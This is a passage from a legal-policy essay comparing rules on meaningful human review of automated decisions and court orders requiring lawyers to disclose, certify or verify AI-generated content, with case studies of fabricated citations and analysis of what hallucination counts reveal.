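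California puts its test in the definition of the technology. The state's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to exist, the reviewer must:

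- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The middle requirement is unusual because the reviewer must actually analyse the output. A Californian reviewer who could have done so but did not fails the test. Article 14(4) of the AI Act, by contrast, lists abilities that a reviewer might never use. The Californian regulations still give businesses an incentive much like Article 22's, since a business that meets all three requirements takes its technology outside the rules, including the duties to notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. The regulator dropped that language before adopting the final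 text, so a tool that strongly influences an attentive human is no longer covered.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this problem. It binds federal departments and covers systems that assist human judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. Its requirements depend on the decision's impact, which is rated on four levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher ones humans must intervene at specific points and make the final decision. Training requirements also rise with the level, and at the highest level the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed the training. But the directive doesn't define what making the final decision involves, so an official who approves everything might satisfy its wording.

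Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, including systems that merely assisted a human. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the Act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences a decision and still lets people seek human review of an adverse result.

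The texts differ most over evidence, and none of them sets a minimum time for a review.

| Text | Competence | Time | Authority | Evidence of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU regulators' guidelines | Yes | None | Yes | Record of the human role in the impact assessment |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
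| UK Information Commissioner's guidance | Yes | No set minimum | Yes | Reviewers must be able to demonstrate genuine assessment |
| California's definition | Yes | None | Yes | Requires analysis, but no record of it |
| Canada's directive | Training, by impact level | None | Human makes the final decision at the two higher levels | Records of the system's decisions |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced) | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |

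### A benefits officer's glance

Suppose a benefits agency's own software recommends refusing a claim because the applicant's income is too high. An officer sees the recommendation and a two-line summary, and clicks "approve" after eight seconds. The officer never opens the applicant's payslips, which show that the income was a single payment of arrears. The officer has been trained, and the agency's rules let them override the software.

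The regulators' guidelines would make it hard for the agency to argue, from the bare wording of Article 22, that a human's approval of the refusal meant the decision was not solely automated. The officer had authority, and presumably competence, but considered no other factors and had no real influence on the outcome. The Uber ruling suggests that, if the applicant sued, the agency would have to explain what the officer had contributed. A manual telling officers to read the payslips would not help the agency much without evidence that this officer had read them.

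The refusal could still be lawful if a law authorised automated decisions on benefits. Under SCHUFA, that law would have to provide safeguards, including at least the rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. If an outside company had supplied the recommendation and officers followed it in nearly every case, the applicant could also argue that the recommendation was itself the decision. That argument is more doubtful here because the software belongs to the agency.

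In the UK, the officer's glance would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so the applicant would be entitled to the new safeguards. If the claim were for a disability benefit and the software used health data, the stricter rule would apply.

California's regulations bind businesses, so they would not apply to a public agency. But if a loan officer at a covered company behaved in the same way, the company's software would fairly clearly come under the rules. The officer may know how to interpret the output and have authority to change the decision, but has not analysed the output with the other relevant information.

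The directive would apply to a Canadian federal department whatever the officer did. If the department's impact assessment put the system at one of the lower levels, the department would not have needed the officer. At a higher level, the applicant would have to argue that an eight-second approval is not a decision by a human, and the directive's text offers little support for that argument.

The example is easy because we know that the officer spent eight seconds on the claim and didn't open the payslips. In a real dispute, the applicant would know neither fact. The file would often contain only an approval and a name, just as it would if the officer had spent half an hour on the claim.

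### Whether monitoring protects people better

Baum and Laux question whether the law should require a human in every decision. They call the role of a human in the loop constitutive, because a decision can't take effect until that person acts, and the role of a human on the loop corrective, because it can take effect without them. Anyone whose sign-off is mandatory has a constitutive role, even if the sign-off is routine. The benefits officer therefore has a constitutive role, although European regulators would probably say that no human meaningfully took part in the decision.

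Their case for monitoring depends on a demanding definition of an overseer, who must be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce the system's risks substantially. Because a human who merely rubber-stamps decisions can satisfy the wording of Article 22, they conclude that well-implemented monitoring under Article 14 may protect people better.

The agency with 10,000 applications shows why this is plausible. In the 28 hours it would spend glancing at every file for ten seconds, it could review about 167 files for ten minutes each. If a monitor can tell which files are doubtful, those reviews are likely to catch more errors than the glances would. A monitor can also notice that refusals have suddenly doubled in one district, which an officer working through individual claims might miss.

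But the advantage depends on choosing the right files. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong. If the monitor picked 167 at random, they would review only about eight of the wrong ones, and the other 492 or so would take effect.

A person's influence on a decision also depends on when they act. A supervisor who holds back suspicious refusals before the letters go out can change the result for those applicants, and Baum and Laux count this as real-time oversight even if the refusals wait in a batch. An auditor who studies last month's refusals can only improve the process for later applicants, unless the agency reopens old cases. A manager can also set limits in advance, such as barring the software from refusing any claim with a missing document. Baum and Laux treat all of these as corrective roles, but only the supervisor can correct a decision about an applicant before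 it takes effect.

Baum and Laux's comparison is a little unfair to Article 22, because it compares that article's bare wording with a well-run version of Article 14. Regulators and the Amsterdam court have already rejected symbolic review under Article 22, and nothing guarantees that monitoring will be less symbolic. Baum and Laux acknowledge that monitoring can be harder than taking part. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation can leave people with a more demanding job and less practice at it.

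An organisation also cannot choose the Article 14 model instead of the Article 22 one. If refusals take effect by default while a supervisor watches a dashboard, most of them are solely automated decisions. The organisation would still need an exception under Article 22, and applicants would keep their right to have a human look at their own case. This seems right, because good monitoring reduces wrong refusals but gives no remedy to a person who has received one.

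The two roles can work together. When the officer who approves claims is also the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux suggest adding a structurally independent person at another level and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the officer and an independent benchmark. In the benefits agency, a colleague from another team could decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's recommendation, and the agency could compare those decisions with the ones the officer approved.

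## Court rules on disclosing, certifying and verifying AI use

Courts have much the same problem as the benefits applicant, since they can't tell from a signature on a brief whether the lawyer has read every case in it or none. Since May 2023, judges in several countries have issued orders that ask more of the person signing. These orders are some of the earliest rules on human review written specifically for generative AI, which produces new text or images.

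The orders often mix three duties. Disclosure is a statement that the filer used AI. Certification is a signed statement that someone made a check. Verification is the check itself, made against a source independent of the AI output, such as a published law report. A lawyer can truthfully disclose that a chatbot drafted a brief and never look up its citations, or sign a certificate without opening any of the cases. Looking up every case keeps invented ones out of court even if the lawyer files no statement.

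### What the orders ask for

On 30 May 2023, five days after Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT in *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas ordered everyone who appeared before him to file a certificate. It had to attest either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language for accuracy, "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Because the order specified what to check against, asking the chatbot whether a case is real, as Schwartz did, would not satisfy it.

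But lawyers had to file Starr's certificate with their notice of appearance, usually before they had written anything. The certificate was a promise about later filings, so it could not show that anyone had checked a particular brief.

The Federal Court of Canada's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains AI-generated content. In the sample wording, the filer states that they used AI "to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". The duty applies when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when the AI only suggests changes that a person then considers and makes by hand. A lawyer who takes over a case must make best efforts to find out whether the previous lawyer's documents contain AI content.

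Under the heading "Human in the loop", the same notice "urges verification" of AI content. A separate principle, "Caution", tells filers to use reliable sources for legal references, such as court websites and CanLII, a free Canadian legal database. The notice therefore requires filers to declare AI content but only encourages them to check it, although whoever signs the filing is still responsible for its accuracy under the ordinary rules. This seems the wrong way round, since a fabricated case is harmful whether or not the first paragraph mentions AI.

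Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes her standing order on AI use in her ruling in *Oneto v. Watson* (2025). Under the order, lawyers must "personally confirm for themselves the accuracy of any content generated by these tools". Any submission with AI content must include a certification that the lead trial lawyer has personally made this check. Lawyers must also keep their prompts in case the court wants to see them.

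Other judges combined the duties in different ways. Within ten days of Starr's order, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI in a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required them to disclose which tool they had used and how. A lawyer with cases before all three judges would have needed three different statements for the same research.

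### Three or four declarations

The Canadian court first announced its disclosure duty in late 2023. In 2024, "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings declared the use of AI, according to Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Crampton suggested that people might not be using AI to draft, might not know about the duty, or might be deliberately ignoring it.

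It is hard to believe that lawyers are widely avoiding AI. Crampton later said in an interview that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands (Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). These lawyers haven't necessarily breached the rule, because using AI to summarise emails or criticise a draft doesn't require a declaration. Nobody knows how many of the 28,000 filings contained AI-generated text, but if only one in a hundred did, at most four of those 280 carried the declaration.

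In October 2025, days before retiring, Crampton warned that the court would not hesitate to increase costs awards against lawyers personally, or to make them explain why they should not be held in contempt. By then the court had made one such award, of $100, against an immigration lawyer who had not disclosed using AI. The court found out because the lawyer's written argument cited two fake cases.

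A disclosure requirement is hard to enforce by itself. If a lawyer uses AI, checks the result carefully and says nothing, the court will probably never know. The court is most likely to notice a missing declaration after it has found a fabricated citation, when it no longer needs the warning the declaration was meant to give.

Lawyers also have a reason not to declare AI use. Under the notice, judges will not draw an adverse inference from a declaration. But Crampton explained that the purpose was to let the other side pay closer attention to citations and evidence, so a lawyer who declares AI use invites an opponent to check the brief closely. This scrutiny is a serious risk for careless lawyers and has little benefit even for careful ones.

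Disclosure can still help if someone acts on it, most plausibly the opposing lawyer, since the court has little time. Its immigration filings rose from 16,700 to more than 24,000 in 2024, without a matching increase in funding.

### Fabricated citations before judges with standing orders

Martínez-Olguín's order was already in place when Edward Quesada, the plaintiff's lawyer in *Oneto*, filed a brief citing three cases that did not exist. The brief lacked the certificate that the order required for AI content, apparently because Quesada did not know that he had used AI. He told the court that he might have copied material from an AI overview in Google's search results, a feature he had learned about from his son after the hearing. He normally downloaded and checked published decisions, but he had cited these cases as unpublished and had not read them. He said he had meant to delete them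 but ran out of time.

A rule that applies only to AI-generated content depends on lawyers recognising that content, which will get harder as search engines and word processors add AI features that users did not request. Quesada could have followed the certificate rule as he understood it and still filed the same brief.

By signing, Quesada certified under Rule 11 that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and Martínez-Olguín held that he breached the rule whether or not AI had supplied the cases. He signed that general certification without reading the cases, so there is little reason to think an additional one would have stopped him.

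In *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), from the same court, the lawyer knew she was using AI. Katherine Cervantes's firm had recently acquired CoCounsel, an AI research tool from the company behind the Westlaw legal database, and she first used it on a letter to the court about evidence. She asked a paralegal to review the citations and did not personally check the fake one. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang called the citation "Frankensteinian" because its party names, docket number, date and court did not belong together.

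Kang's standing order required lawyers to understand the limitations of any AI tools they used and to keep records that could prove their compliance. It also required them to disclose their use of such tools, and Kang faulted Cervantes for not doing so. Cervantes first implied that the software had malfunctioned, then suggested a copy-and-paste error. Kang considered the first explanation highly improbable, but he left the exact cause undecided, concluding that he did not need to find it because someone should have caught the citation anyway.

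Cervantes's account also differs from Quesada's in that she said she had arranged a check. The check missed one citation, so an order should specify who must do the checking and what it involves. Martínez-Olguín's wording requires the lead lawyer to do the verification personally, which would have ruled out leaving it to a paralegal. It does not specify whether the lawyer must look up the case's title, read the decision, or compare the decision with the sentence citing it.

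### From AI use to the citations themselves

Some courts have moved away from asking about AI. In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule much like Starr's, which would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed its output for accuracy. Some lawyers called the change unnecessary and others said it did not go far enough, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for what they filed and that using AI would be no excuse.

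Florida went from local disclosure orders to a statewide rule about citations in five months. On 15 January 2026, Miami-Dade County's courts began to apply an order on generative AI, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). Its preamble states that AI-generated information "must have appropriate human oversight". Christopher Benjamin, a county judge there, explained the order to local lawyers in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* and presented it as reinforcing long-standing duties of competence and candour.

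Broward County issued an order similar to neighbouring Miami-Dade's. Jax Daily Record reported in *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence* that both orders required lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose AI-generated documents and certify their accuracy, with penalties that could include contempt proceedings. Miami-Dade later rescinded its order and replaced it with *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). In May the two circuits released matching orders, and Broward's chief judge stressed the importance of uniformity, according to WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026).

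A week later, on 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida changed its rule on signing filings in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Anyone who signs a filing now vouches that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June. It covers people without lawyers and does not require anyone to disclose AI use, as the National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) points out. In a companion order, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) stopped the state's circuits from adding their own disclosure or certification rules.

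The Florida wording is easier to test than anything in the January orders. A judge who suspects a false citation can look for the case, and if it does not exist, the representation is false. The judge does not need to know whether the signer used AI, recognised it as AI, or made a reasonable effort.

"Accurately cited" is less clear. It would presumably cover a wrong page number or an invented quotation. But if it applies only to the reference itself, the new words would not cover an authority cited for a point it doesn't support. The rule would be stronger if the signer also had to represent that each authority supports the point for which the filing cites it.

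Since December 2024, Ontario's civil rules have required every factum, the written argument that a party files, to include a signed statement about its authorities, whether or not anyone used AI. The lawyer, or someone the lawyer has specifically authorised, certifies that they are "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority listed in the factum". The rules presume that a decision is authentic if it appears on a court's website, on CanLII or with a commercial publisher of court decisions, which gives lawyers an easy and definite way to comply.

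Ontario's certificate refers to whether the signer is satisfied, while Florida's refers to the authorities themselves. An Ontario lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot could argue that they were satisfied, though a court would probably be unsympathetic after several years of publicity. Authenticity is also narrower than accuracy, because an authentic decision can be irrelevant to the argument. Ontario's courts were still developing policies and guidance on AI in June 2026, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026).

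| Rule | When the duty applies | What the filer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr's order, 2023 | Every case before the judge | AI will not draft anything, or a human will check what it drafts |
| Canada's Federal Court, 2024 notice | The document contains AI-generated content | The filer used AI, and in which paragraphs |
| Judge Martínez-Olguín's order | The submission contains AI-generated content | The lead trial lawyer has personally verified it |
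| Ontario, since December 2024 | Every factum | The signer is satisfied that the authorities are authentic |
| Miami-Dade and Broward, January 2026 | The filer used generative AI | The filer used AI, and the content is accurate |
| Florida, since June 2026 | Every signed court filing | The authorities exist and are accurately cited |

American courts have taken different approaches to AI use. The federal districts of Nebraska and Hawaii require disclosure and certification in every courtroom, and the Eastern District of Michigan has proposed to do the same. New York's statewide court rule on AI, Part 161, largely reflects duties that lawyers and judges already had, according to NYSBA's *AI and the Courts*.

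### Witnesses, experts and lawyers in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, decided in January 2025 to examine whether lawyers' use of AI in court documents needed new rules. Its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists pleadings, witness statements and expert reports among the documents covered by the working group's terms of reference. An interim report followed on 17 February 2026 and a final report on 29 October.

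The final report recommends against a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's argument) or other advocacy documents. Lawyers would not have to name their tools either, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group also decided against requiring parties to ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). Reed Smith's *A(I) believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains that the consultation had found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough for advocacy documents.

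Witnesses would face stricter rules. A witness of fact, who gives evidence about what they saw or did, would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. The aim is for people to give evidence in their own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Experts could use AI to produce the substance of a report, but would have to declare that use in enough detail for the other side and the court to test their evidence.

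This division makes sense because some material is easier for other people to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case cited by a lawyer exists, so knowing how the lawyer found it adds little. A witness's memory can't be looked up, so if a chatbot turns "I think the car was going fast" into "the vehicle was travelling at excessive speed", the opposing lawyer may have no way to discover that the certainty came from the software. A declaration of AI use supplies information that a later check might never recover. An expert's report is between the two, since another expert can repeat a calculation but needs to know how the first one did it.

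Lawyers fear that the word "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. For example, a solicitor might use AI to find gaps in a chronology and then ask the witness about them. The answers would be the witness's own, but the AI would have influenced the questions. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had exempted tasks such as transcription and spell checking from its proposed declaration. The working group later stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI rather than with the tool. That clarification helps with transcription and spell checking, but it doesn't resolve the chronology example.

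During the consultation, an association of personal injury lawyers objected to declarations about AI use in witness statements, warning that they would make work less efficient and lead to "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the declaration itself that distract from the case (Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*). Satellite litigation is a real risk, since an opponent could demand to know exactly what software a witness's solicitor had used. But the harm from rewording a witness's memory is hard to undo at trial, and the people who prepare the statement are best placed to prevent it.

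The working group's terms of reference did not cover people who represent themselves, though the group recommended urgent work on guidance for them. This leaves a large gap in a scheme that relies on professional duties, because these litigants have no professional regulator. Canada's Federal Court applied its declaration to everyone because it thought it unfair to put an extra AI duty only on self-represented people, who, unlike lawyers, are not officers of the court.

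The English proposals are not yet rules. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would first have to draft a practice direction covering, among other things, lawyers' existing responsibility for accuracy and the available sanctions. Within days of the final report, however, a judge told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

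### Whether the orders help

Supporters of AI orders see them partly as a way to educate lawyers. Schwartz did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, and a court form describing the risk might have alerted him before he filed. An order also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Kang cited his standing order and the many public warnings when he explained why Cervantes's failure to check showed a lack of diligence.

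This argument supports warning lawyers, which a court can do without making them sign anything. Requiring a signature is meant to make lawyers pay attention and to give the court someone to hold responsible. *Mata* gives little reason to expect either, since LoDuca signed his filing under penalty of perjury without looking up a single authority. A signature may do more for lawyers who would check if reminded than for those who have decided to trust somebody else, but nobody knows how common each kind is.

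In 2023, almost as soon as the orders appeared, Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, who work on computer science at the University of Waterloo, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, argued that the orders duplicated lawyers' existing duties and could deter them from legitimate uses of AI. They also worried that vague definitions would cover ordinary tools. Baylson's order, for example, covered the use of AI "in any way". Read literally, this might require a declaration from anyone who ran a grammar checker on a brief, and a judge who received hundreds of such declarations would soon stop reading them.

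The charge of duplication is mostly right about citations in the US federal courts. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry, and the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 2024 that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite and so confirm that they exist. But Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, and Cervantes's letter in *Hill* concerned such a dispute. Kang noted the exemption and relied instead on the court's local rules and its inherent authority to impose sanctions. A standing order that covers every document can therefore require something that Rule 11 does not.

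There is less evidence that the orders deter legitimate use. If more than half of the lawyers at Canadian conferences use AI, the disclosure duty has not stopped most of them from using it, although it might have stopped some from using it on court documents. Court records don't show when a lawyer avoids a useful research tool, so the deterrent effect could be substantial without anyone noticing. It would probably do the most harm to people without lawyers, for whom a chatbot may be the only help they can afford.

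Courts enforce their AI orders despite these objections. In *Oneto*, Martínez-Olguín fined Quesada $1,000 for violating her standing order, Rule 11 and his ethical duties. But even if a court has the power to demand a certificate, the certificate may not change what lawyers check.

Ryan Walter, in the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), argues that the certificates make no difference, because a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11 will also ignore an extra form. Walter would instead require lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite, so that software could reject a filing if one was missing. As evidence that disclosure rules are failing, the article cites over 1,500 AI hallucinations caught in US filings in three years, more than 650 of them in the first five months of 2026.

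Those figures show that the orders have not ended the problem, but not whether they have reduced it. Far more lawyers and litigants use AI than in 2023, and courts have become better at spotting invented cases, so the count could rise even if every order worked. The count also includes courts that never issued an order. Measuring the orders' effect would require knowing how many fabricated citations the judges who issued them would have received without them.

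There does not seem to be a study of whether disclosure rules, certification rules or Florida's newer rule reduce fabricated citations. One would be feasible, because many federal courthouses assign cases to judges largely at random, and some judges have AI orders while colleagues in the same courthouse do not. Researchers could sample briefs from each group, look up every citation and compare the rates of fabrication. They would have to search the briefs themselves instead of counting reported incidents. Judges who issue AI orders may also look harder for fake cases, which would make the orders appear to fail where they were enforced best.

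## What citation failures show about human review and what they do not

Counts of fake citations can't settle whether court orders work, but they also feed a much broader argument, that human review is a weak safeguard for AI output in general. The argument is tempting because looking up a case is about the easiest check a reviewer could face. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The person who signed the document had a duty to check it and risked punishment for not doing so.
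2. That person knew the subject and was free to delete any citation.
3. Checking that a source exists is cheap and has a definite answer.
4. Signers filed fabricated citations anyway.
5. So giving someone the duty to check does not ensure that a check happens.
6. Review is probably weaker still when an output has no definite right answer, as with a benefits decision or a diagnosis.

Step 5 is only a claim that there is no guarantee, so one clear counterexample, such as *Mata v. Avianca*, is enough to establish it. Showing that reviewers usually fail, or that they do worse at harder tasks, would take far more evidence.

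### Who gets caught

The main record of these failures is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the downloadable file. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by late November.

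Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee provisionally attributed 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest were mixed or unclear.

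Self-represented litigants do not fit the argument well. They had a duty not to mislead the court, but nobody chose them for their legal knowledge, and many did not know that a chatbot could invent a case.

Checking may not have been cheap for these litigants either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the United States has no complete free database of its case law, and that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query. In their test of AI citation checkers, 132 of the genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a large free collection, so someone who finds nothing there can't be sure that the case is fake. Checking is easier in Canada, where one tribunal remarked that it took only "a simple search on CanLII". The nonprofit behind CourtListener offers free checking tools, which Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI's Legal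 Work Against Real Court Records*, but a litigant has to know that the citations need checking.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn studied the lawyers at fault in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, with decisions from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn read the orders, identified the firms and looked up their size. Of the 129 firms and public offices, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. These lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

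Small firms may check less carefully, since they have fewer people to share the work, but Pfefferkorn's figures don't show this. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, and the figures don't include their share of court filings. If small firms wrote 90% of AI-assisted briefs, we would expect them to account for 90% of the failures even if they checked as carefully as large firms. Large firms may also catch mistakes before filing, or settle the matter quietly with an opponent, and neither would produce a court decision.

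### One count, many failure rates

Charlotin says the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons why the database must miss many fake citations. Some go unnoticed, judges don't mention others in a decision, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are seldom in the databases that researchers search.

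The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown, so the count cannot yield a failure rate. Suppose each of Vaquill's 587 entries involving American lawyers represents one bad filing, and the database holds somewhere between a tenth and all of the bad filings. If American lawyers have filed between 100,000 and 10 million AI-assisted documents since 2023, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.006% to about 6%.

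| Assumed AI-assisted filings | If the database holds every bad filing | If it holds one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 17 |
| 10 million | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

The highest of these rates is a thousand times the lowest, yet all four are consistent with the same 587 entries. A judge would see a fake case every few weeks if the rate were 1 in 17, while at 1 in 17,000 lawyers might be more reliable with AI than they ever were with page numbers.

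Even the true rate of bad filings would not show how well people review AI drafts, since some filings are clean only because the AI made no mistake. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. A version from 2024 invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so for 6.57%. If each citation in a ten-citation draft had the same, independent chance of being invented or mismatched, about 12% of drafts from the 2024 version would contain at least one such error, compared with about 49% of drafts from GPT-5.1.

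In the worst cell of the table, 5,870 of 100,000 filings were bad. If the lawyers had used the better model, about 12,000 drafts would have contained a fake citation and they would have caught roughly half. If they had used GPT-5.1, about 49,000 drafts would have contained one and they would have caught 88%. The same number of bad filings could therefore come from fairly careless reviewers with a good tool or much more careful ones with a poor tool.

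Academic publishing offers better figures, because researchers can search whole collections of papers instead of waiting for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another team's audit of 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences, which found that the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

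The conference figures are useful because they show what share of papers had invented references. Thousands of authors published papers at these conferences, and in 2025 the audit found no invented references in about 97% of the papers. That is sharply worse than before, but it does not suggest that reviewers never check. The rate is also not a test of review, because many authors may not have used AI to write their references.

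Such audits can also greatly overcount fabricated citations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The corrected version, which used the papers' source files, put the rate at about 0.14%. The original method had misread and misclassified genuine references. Anyone auditing court filings would face the same risk, particularly when using a free database that lacks some real cases.

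### Neglect, inability and professional ethics

A fake citation in a court filing is weak evidence of how well people can review AI output unless someone examined the citation and wrongly concluded that it was real. In most of the well-documented cases, the lawyers did not check. LoDuca opened none of the cases in *Mata*, and Quesada had not read the ones he cited in *Oneto*. The paralegal in *Hill v. Workday* may be an exception, if the check that Cervantes described took place.

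Many of the people who signed these filings had asked the AI for help themselves and wanted its answer to be right. A caseworker who receives a recommendation from a system somebody else runs is in a different position. The rules still made the signers the reviewers, since nobody else had the duty to check before filing. But a user's failure to start reviewing is weak evidence that trained reviewers can't do it.

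LLRX's *It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer* concludes that the whole subject is a matter of professional ethics. It argues that a lawyer who files an invented case has "signed and submitted a document they had not read", and that the software that produced it is irrelevant. The article compares the lawyer to a doctor who countersigns a lab result without looking, or an engineer who stamps unchecked drawings, because each had a duty to verify and the means to do it, and chose not to. It says the profession needs to enforce its existing rules and teach lawyers how AI works.

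The ethical diagnosis has much to support it. Lawyers copied citations from each other's briefs long before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021 and found more than ten citation errors made by humans. An unread citation copied from an old brief usually led to a real case, though, so lawyers who skipped the check seldom suffered for it. AI may have exposed this bad habit more than it created it. The ethical diagnosis also fits LoDuca better than automation bias does, because he was trusting a colleague and not a machine.

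Many of these lawyers probably did act unethically, but their failures are still relevant to oversight. Legislators who require a reviewer have to rely on the people available, some of whom will be lazy, rushed or too trusting. If licensed professionals with a duty of honesty to the court skip a quick check, a rule that relies on conscientiousness alone has a problem wherever it applies. Many of the reviewers the AI Act relies on will have no professional licence to lose. Judging the lawyers' conduct unethical leaves open how to write a rule that works when some reviewers behave badly.

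It fits the self-represented litigants much less well. LLRX concedes that the lapses seemed acceptable even to lawyers because they did not know how AI works.

### *Johnson v. Dunn* and the threat of punishment

*Johnson v. Dunn* is a better test of the argument than *Mata* because ignorance was not much of an excuse. Lawyers from Butler Snow, a large Southern firm, were defending against a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama. In 2025 they filed two motions about the exchange of evidence, which together contained five citations invented by ChatGPT.

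In *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track to sanctions* (2025), the retired judge Laura Halgren describes how unverified citations got into two motions. William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to a partner, Matthew Reeves, who added cases from ChatGPT to support some general points and did not verify them. Cranford signed both motions without checking the additions, and did not know that Reeves had used AI. William Lunsford, the partner in charge of the client's work, reviewed one motion after the additions and did not check the citations either. Lunsford told the court that his team would reuse material from earlier cases because his cases often resembled each other.

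The firm had policies and controls on AI and had repeatedly warned its lawyers about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). Reeves therefore knew the risk. By July 2025, dozens of lawyers had also been publicly sanctioned over fake AI citations. None of the three lawyers checked the citations, despite duty, knowledge of the risk, warnings and a real prospect of punishment.

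Judge Anna Manasco did not fine the three lawyers, as Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys* reports. She decided that a fine would not be enough, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, courts would not have so many earlier cases to cite. Instead, she publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give her order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

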